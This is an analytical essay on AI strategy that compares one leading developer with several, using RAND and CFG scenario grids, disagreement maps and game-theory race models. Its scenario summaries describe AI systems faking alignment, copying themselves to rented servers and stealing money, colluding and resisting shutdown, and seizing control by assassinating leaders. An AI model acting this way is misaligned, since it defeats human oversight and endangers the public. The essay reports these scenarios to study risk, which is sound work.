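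The loss-of-control ratings follow the speed of AI development, not the number of developers. The American project has one leader and the Light-Touch world has many competitors, yet both get the worst rating. Sabotage gets a better rating because it slows development, and a Halt gets the best. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so in their view a leader with a head start of a year or two would fail in much the same way as many competitors would.

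When alignment is very hard, it matters less whether one developer leads or several compete. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader with time to spare has a 2 percent chance of aligning its system and a hurried rival has a 1 percent chance. The chance that the single leader fails is 98 percent. With five hurried rivals whose results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 95 percent. Even if one success is enough, having five developers instead of one improves the odds by only three percentage points.

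Suppose instead that the leader has a 60 percent chance of success and five hurried rivals have a 40 percent chance each. There is then a 92 percent chance that at least one of the five rivals succeeds, but only a 1 percent chance that they all do. Having several developers would therefore be much safer than having one if a single success is enough to prevent catastrophe, but much more dangerous if a single failure is enough to cause it. The dispute over whether to concentrate or spread AI development thus matters most when alignment is moderately difficult.

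The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and depend on that pessimism. Someone who shares Forethought's estimate that the risk is below 10 percent would have little reason to rate both the national project and the competing companies "high". Barnett and Scher admit that a Halt is hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy, since people would still have to decide what to do with the time.

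Plan A and MIRI agree on much of what governments should do first, including tracking chips and preparing to pause. In a reply to a sceptical reader, the AI Futures Project identified two questions that separate it from people who find the rest of its plan unsafe: whether people can control AI as capable as the best human experts, and whether such AI could then solve alignment within a couple of years. If solving alignment took longer, the pause would have to be longer. If people couldn't control such AI at all, the pause would have to begin at a lower level of capability, which would bring Plan A closer to MIRI's Halt.

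### How dangerous the default is

The choice between Plan A and continuing without a deal depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is by default. Davidson gives two extreme cases. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster can add little risk. If the default risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented a software explosion, a failed deal could cause a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

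How reliable the deal would have to be depends on the risk without it and the risks if it holds or fails. Suppose the risk is 99 percent without a deal, 15 percent if the deal holds and 100 percent if it fails. The deal is then worth trying if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of holding. If those risks are instead 10, 3 and 60 percent, it needs at least about an 88 percent chance of holding, and few arms control agreements would be that likely to last ten years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count.

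Someone closer to Kokotajlo's view might put the default risk at 60 percent. If a deal would cut that risk to 15 percent if it held but raise it to 90 percent if it failed, it would need more than a 40 percent chance of holding to lower the overall risk.

Davidson's second case changes takeoff speed as well as the difficulty of alignment. If an intelligence explosion would happen anyway, and the risk is 10 percent only because alignment is fairly easy, a faster explosion should add less risk. If it raised the risk to 20 percent instead of 60, the deal would need about a 59 percent chance of holding. That is still far more than the 1 percent that would be enough for someone who expects almost certain extinction without a deal.

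## Scenario grids and maps of disagreement

Most of the strategies so far assume either that one developer leads or that several do. Two studies from July 2025 explicitly varied this assumption, with some scenarios about a single leader and others about a close race. Neither study settles whether a single leader or a close race is safer, partly because other assumptions change along with the number of developers.

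### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts futures by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by who gains power as a result.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors** | A coalition of democracies leads | A new cold war with China | AGI spreads to almost anyone | A treaty follows an accident, and both powers evade it |
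| **One actor** | American dominance, as in the 1990s | Chinese dominance | AI systems take control | China turns to force to stop an American lead |

The RAND team tested early versions of these stories in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. Many interviewees thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, though some worried that concentrated power would threaten democracy. The team listed the assumptions each story depends on, so that officials could watch for signs that an assumption was failing.

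In the decentralised story "The Wild Frontier", advanced chips become easy to buy, and powerful models spread because companies publish them, thieves steal them or training is cheap. Careful developers try to control superintelligence, but reckless ones build it too. People give AI systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some of the systems damage infrastructure. Governments face criminals, hostile states, mass automation and malfunctioning AI at once. The story depends on AGI being cheap. If it stayed expensive, only large companies and states could build it, which is what Pavel and colleagues assume in their cold war scenario.

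"The AGI Coup", from the centralised row, is a misalignment scenario. A few rich companies use AI to speed up their research until they have clearly superhuman systems, and armies come to rely on these. The systems seek power, work together and become too essential to switch off. This requires that AI develops goals that conflict with human interests, that human overseers miss or excuse its misbehaviour, that the systems collude, and that together they can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues find the last condition hard to assess and don't try to describe how a coup would work.

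This story is in the row for a single leader, but it has several companies racing each other, and the safeguards fail because they rush. It is therefore poor evidence that a single leader makes AI takeover more likely. The scenario of American dominance does have a single leader and ends well, but Pavel and colleagues assume that alignment succeeds both there and in the coalition of democracies. Because the difficulty of alignment changes from story to story, comparing the two rows can't show the effect of the number of developers alone.

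The balance between attack and defence also differs between the stories. In the coalition story, neither has the advantage, so the United States lets AI spread among its allies. In the story of American dominance, AI finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so the government takes direct control. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not fully independent.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

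*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, combines centralisation with the speed of AI progress. It has five scenarios, each with two possible endings.

| Scenario | Milder ending | Harsher ending | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau:** slow progress, many developers | AI becomes an everyday tool | Criminals use open models for mass hacking | Whether a huge training run succeeds and a rival publishes a similar model |
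| **Big AI:** moderate progress, a few American companies | Europe builds a competitive alternative | American companies suspend services in Europe | How far American restrictions reach, and whether Europe has its own model |
| **Diplomacy:** fast progress, limits on releasing models | A licensing treaty allows safe progress | The limits give way to rivalry | Whether researchers learn to detect deceptive AI |
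| **Arms race:** fast progress, two national projects | An uneasy truce | War over Taiwan | Whether leaders back down |
| **Take-off:** very fast progress, leaders in America and China | Abundance, with AI largely in charge | AI systems seize control | Whether the systems were aligned |

A scenario's position in the grid strongly affects which danger people face. Open models bring hacking, a few dominant companies bring dependence on them, and rival national projects bring the threat of war. But every position has both a milder and a harsher ending. In Big AI and Arms race, the ending depends mostly on what governments do, while in Plateau and Take-off it depends mostly on technical facts that nobody in the story can control.

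Luck and policy both affect the outcome in Diplomacy, and the story doesn't show how much each matters. It begins with a model called Nova copying itself to rented servers and stealing about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. In the milder ending, researchers find a reliable way to tell whether a model is being deceptive, and six months later they can prevent it. In the harsher ending, developers adopt designs whose reasoning people can't read, and governments won't let outside researchers study the best models.

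The two Take-off endings are the most relevant to misalignment. They share one history until early 2030, and no decision after that point explains why they differ. In the shared history, developers postpone safety work because a delay might give rivals a six-month advantage. A few researchers at the leading American company suspect that its models only pretend to be aligned, but executives dismiss the concern. By 2030 AI is running whole organisations. In one ending it mostly looks after people, while in the other drones assassinate dozens of leaders in 2032 and the survivors discover that most advanced systems had been misaligned all along.

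Having several developers doesn't help in the harsher ending. The misaligned systems have different goals, but they negotiate instead of fighting, then build a joint successor that serves all of their goals. *AI 2027* has almost the same twist. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, also advised CFG, so the resemblance is not independent support for the idea that rival systems would cooperate against people.

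### What the two axes hide

The Centre for Future Generations started its scenarios from many more variables than the grid displays. It reduced 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. Its researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. The nine questions included whether a method exists for aligning AI too capable for people to check and whether one developer is at least a year ahead, but neither is on the grid's two axes.

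None of the nine questions is about whether the leader would spend its lead on safety or use its AI to seize power. The researchers also left out decisive strategic advantage, because they thought superintelligence would probably produce it, and extremely sudden takeoff, because they thought its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. Both are central to Bostrom's argument about a single winner, so any test of that argument has to include them.

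How the researchers discarded combinations also affects what a reader can conclude. They treated alignment as a less critical concern wherever AI doesn't automate its own research, which helps explain why neither Plateau ending involves AI takeover. They left out futures in which very powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because they considered these less useful to officials, not because they considered them unlikely. A count of the bad endings in worlds with open models would therefore partly reflect that choice. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who collect the scenarios in *Advanced AI*, add that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's place on them is approximate.

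Neither CFG nor RAND assigned probabilities to its scenarios. CFG considered doing so but preferred to have officials think about each possibility, while RAND chose extreme outcomes over likely ones. Scenarios without probabilities can help a government see how a policy could fail, but not decide whether to adopt it. A plan that works in six of RAND's eight scenarios would still be more likely to fail than succeed if the other two had a combined probability of 60 percent. Barnett and Scher do rate the dangers of their four trajectories, but they don't estimate how likely each one is.

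### A map of linked questions

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a report by Sam Clarke and colleagues, summarizes an attempt to show how the assumptions depend on each other. The project builds on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Such a map links each question to those whose answers depend on it. The project team also built a first software version that could take probabilities, so that two people could enter their own and see where they disagree.

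One way to model the risk is to link takeoff speed to decisive advantage, and decisive advantage to catastrophe. An earlier paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), uses a similar chain that starts with an AI that improves itself. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the links. A fast takeoff raises the risk of catastrophe by making both a decisive advantage and misalignment more likely.

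| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one project gains a decisive advantage | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance that the winning project's AI is misaligned | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of catastrophe by this path | 24 percent | 2 percent |

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 80 percent likely gets a total risk of about 20 percent, while someone who thinks it is 5 percent likely gets about 3 percent. They agree on every number in the table and disagree only about how likely a fast takeoff is.

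In a map like this, changing the takeoff speed also changes the chances of a decisive advantage and of misalignment, which avoids the main weakness of changing one assumption at a time. But the map covers only the paths drawn on it. For example, the 2 percent for a slow takeoff leaves out Critch's production web, where no single project wins. Without a separate branch for such failures, the map would make a world with many developers look safer than it is.

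The probabilities are a bigger weakness. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so nobody can check whether 60 percent is a better estimate than 30. People may also be answering different questions, because researchers define takeoff in different ways, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Bostrom's definition concerns only how long a takeoff lasts, but a government may care more about whether it could see the change coming in time to respond.

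Sceptics also differ in their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Some speakers argue that physical limits and infrastructure will prevent a fast takeover. Others argue that developers will build AI gradually and add safeguards at each stage. On the map above, the physical argument lowers the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, while the safeguards argument mainly lowers that of misalignment. Two sceptics could therefore reach the same overall estimate of risk and still disagree about whether a long lead is useful.

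MTAIR was hard for others to take up. The team built its model in Analytica, a commercial program whose free version could edit only small models. The preface to *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a successor project, calls the original approach pioneering but "arduously manual". The successor aims to automate the work using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked questions where each answer has a probability given the answers it depends on. Automation could make it practical to map and compare dozens of arguments, but the probabilities would still be guesses.

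### Which questions explain the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a study that asked people to estimate the risk from AI and measured which questions divided them. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12 percent.

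The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. For each one, they forecast the risk twice, once assuming the answer was yes and once assuming it was no. A question scored well if its answer was expected to bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

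This result suggests that a single discovery is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. It is weaker evidence against question maps in general, because the study was small and this part covered only questions with answers by 2030. The difficulty of aligning superintelligence might explain much more of the gap and still not be testable by then.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement. It suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon AI becomes dangerous. However, the long-range question also counted harms short of extinction, such as very low wellbeing, which would bring the answers closer anyway.

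The study measured disagreement about the size of the risk, but not about whether one leader or several would reduce it. RAND's exercises on the day after AGI come nearer to that question, because participants had to recommend a response by the US government. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. That fits the idea that beliefs about a decisive advantage drive support for a national lead. But someone who already favours an aggressive response may also find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in.

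## Mathematical race models and a worked calculation

Unlike in the scenario grids, in a mathematical model the number of developers can vary while everything else stays fixed, though the model leaves out most of what makes the scenarios realistic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

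### Racing to the precipice

The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is near zero, recklessness does.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
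- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, which is the simplest form of the safety tax. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' AI can neither cause nor prevent a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

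Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to that team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

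se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With two teams, the formula gives a safety level of 1, so both are completely safe.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams take the risks. A strong team expects to win anyway, so taking risks would endanger it for little gain.

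If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

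With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. The case for a national lead rests on the same reasoning, but in the model, each month of lead allows less safety when the rival is more hostile. This reasoning assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety.

Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster:

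| What teams know | Risk when μ is low | "Low" means below | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

With μ at 2, the formulas give these results:

| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know their own | Know everyone's |
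|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

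The most surprising result is that teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. Whether private or public capabilities are safer depends on the other quantities. With μ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 56 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) get a different ranking from a later model. They find public information generally less risky than private information, though they point out that states that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart, and compete less, or that they are close, and cut safety drastically. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

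Neither result is strong evidence against the research transparency in *AI 2040: Plan A*. That transparency is meant to support an agreement, and the competitors in these models can't make one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy could hinder such an agreement.

### When countries would choose to race

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race and ask how dangerous it is. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. Each country either develops AI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misaligned AI, misuse and war. (This c is unrelated to the capability in the previous model.) A country that keeps to the normal pace while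 its rival accelerates still has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected benefit of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this benefit is greater than c, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

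For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The benefit of accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's payoff when the shared cost is below that threshold and when it is above it.

| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 26 | 6 |
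| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Governments could therefore make cooperation possible by sharing the benefits of AGI, which brings B closer to A, or by agreeing that the danger is greater than they had thought. They could also make cutting corners less effective, which raises x. None of this is enough by itself, because even at a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too. Verification is useful because it changes that expectation. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion with their trust dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

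A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the threshold as a probability of catastrophe. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe, a country prefers a mutual pause to building alone when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Many people who want to race would agree that the risk is that high, so they would need to explain why they value winning so much.

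In both of these models, a second racer doesn't increase the danger. The RAND report assigns the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do, and the forum post assumes that only the winner's AI matters. If every misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, joining the race would add a further risk. In the example above, suppose the second country to accelerate adds another 30 to the shared cost. A country that joined its rival would receive 0, while one that held back would receive 6, so it should hold back even if its rival accelerates. The post's author makes the same point in the comments. The belief that one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe is usually a reason to want fewer developers, but it is also a reason for a country to stay out of the race.

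Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once. Suppose that the shared cost is 10, and that a round without AGI brings a country 5 if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate, 8 if it accelerates alone and 2 if only its rival does. If there is a 90 percent chance that a round will pass without AGI, the threat is enough to keep both countries holding back. At 50 percent it isn't, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish a country that accelerates. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain when both sides think AGI is some way off.

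Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about repeated play. It models the United States and China and finds that they would sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This resembles the forecast behind MAIM. Competition intensifies when Root adds repeated play, the option of striking first or "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Both RAND papers therefore find that fear of a common disaster is what could move rivals towards restraint.

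A leader might also share some of its technical discoveries if the trailing country gives up a dangerous line of work. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this pact in *The IAEA Solution*. Whether it can hold without outside enforcement depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Why safer technology can increase the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on international technology races, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) explain why making powerful AI safer might make a race more dangerous.

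In this model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology without risk, but its rival may deploy first.

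Suppose a government considers a powerful AI system's 21 percent chance of disaster too high and uses a weaker version with a 5 percent chance instead. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 16 percent. The government accepts this and switches, so the risk it takes rises from 5 percent to 16 percent. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

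Stafford and colleagues give a numerical example in which one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The states' behaviour depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is each time a state deploys it:

- Above about 20 percent, both states wait. If the one behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state behind still waits, but both would deploy the most powerful version if it caught up.
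- Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

The total risk jumps each time the technology becomes safe enough to cross a threshold. Below 17 percent, the states' behaviour can't become more reckless, so further safety improvements reduce the risk. Greater enmity raises the thresholds, because states that hate losing will accept more danger. Safety research is therefore least likely to backfire in a fierce race, where every state is already deploying its most powerful systems.

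This suggests that a partial solution to alignment could be dangerous if it led a cautious developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. It doesn't mean alignment research is a bad idea, but Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider waiting to share some results until they can reduce the danger substantially.

The model by Stafford and colleagues also complicates the argument for a long lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger gap between the top two teams always allows more safety when capabilities are public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the lagging state. If that state is far behind or only moderately hostile, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If it is very hostile and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it gambles on deploying too early, and the leader may hurry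 to act first. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the lagging state can achieve the same performance with less risk.

The pattern is similar with three states. One leader and two followers are safest when enmity is low or the followers' technology is poor, while a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology is good. In between, two leaders and one follower can be safest. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in the model, and Stafford and colleagues think it may be more effective for outsiders to do that than to try to widen or narrow the gap.

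### One leader or five developers: an illustration

These models mostly describe how competition changes developers' behaviour. They leave out that each additional developer adds another chance of failure and another chance of success. The calculation below combines both effects, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of the real risks.

Suppose that a single leader has a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe. The alternative is five developers who finish at about the same time, each with a probability p of building a misaligned AI. If their results are independent, the total risk is

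- 1 − (1 − p)⁵ if one failure suffices for catastrophe
- p⁵ if one success suffices to prevent it.

If each of the five is as careful as the leader, p is 10 percent. The total risk is then about 41 percent if one failure is enough to cause disaster, and 0.001 percent if one success is enough to prevent it. The leader alone, with a risk of 10 percent, is much safer than the five under the first assumption and much more dangerous under the second.

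Now suppose that racing makes the five developers less careful and doubles p to 20 percent. The risk rises to 67 percent if one failure is enough and to 0.03 percent if one success is enough. The ranking doesn't change in either case. If one success is enough, p would have to exceed 63 percent before five independent developers were more dangerous than the leader.

Shared flaws, which Vaid's experiments make more plausible, matter much more. Let q be the chance that all five developers share the same fate, so that either all their systems are misaligned or none is. Otherwise their results are independent. The total risk becomes

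- qp + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − p)⁵] if one failure suffices
- qp + (1 − q)p⁵ if one success suffices.

With q at 50 percent and p still at 20 percent, the risk is 44 percent if one failure suffices. If one success suffices, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 plus a tiny remainder, or about 10 percent. This is about the same as the single leader's risk, so the large advantage of having five developers disappears. If q or p were any higher, the leader would be safer under both assumptions.

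The leader's 10 percent leaves out Forethought's main worry, that whoever controls an aligned AI might abuse that power. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance of this, and that it would be as bad as a takeover by misaligned AI. The leader's total risk is then

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28, or 28 percent.

A reader may also be unsure whether one failure or one success suffices. The last column of the table shows how confident that reader would have to be, if one of the two assumptions must be true.

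| Assumptions, added one at a time | One leader | Five developers, if one failure suffices | Five developers, if one success suffices | Five are safer if the chance that one failure suffices is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally careful | 10 percent | 41 percent | 0.001 percent | below 24 percent |
| Racing doubles each developer's risk | 10 percent | 67 percent | 0.03 percent | below 15 percent |
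| Even chance of a shared fate | 10 percent | 44 percent | 10 percent | never, by a tiny margin |
| Leader may abuse its power | 28 percent | 44 percent | 10 percent | below 54 percent |

In the first two rows, changing the assumption from one failure being enough to one success being enough reverses the ranking. In the third, the same change produces only a tie. Adding the risk of abuse breaks the tie in favour of the five developers, but the leader is still safer if one failure is enough. The chance of abuse would have to be above about 37 percent to reverse that result.

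An agreement that stopped the race could also reverse this result. If the five developers were as careful as the leader, p would return to 10 percent. If there was still an even chance of a shared fate and one failure was enough to cause a catastrophe, their risk would be 25 percent, slightly less than the leader's 28 percent. Someone who thinks a single failure would be catastrophic could therefore prefer several developers who weren't racing to a leader who couldn't be trusted.

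The calculation assumes that none of the five developers would abuse their power, although they might collude or one might overpower the others. It also leaves out war, criminal misuse and the gradual loss of human control that Critch describes. The assumptions that a single success or a single failure decides the outcome are also extremes. Two aligned systems might contain one misaligned system but not three, and the outcome could depend on which systems had more computing power.

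The result depends most on the assumption that all five developers finish together. If the first to finish dominates the rest, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the other four neither add to the danger nor protect against it. The risk of misalignment is then the winner's own 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single leader that can be more careful because it doesn't have to race. The winner could also abuse its power, just as a single leader could, which brings the total risk to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2), or 36 percent.
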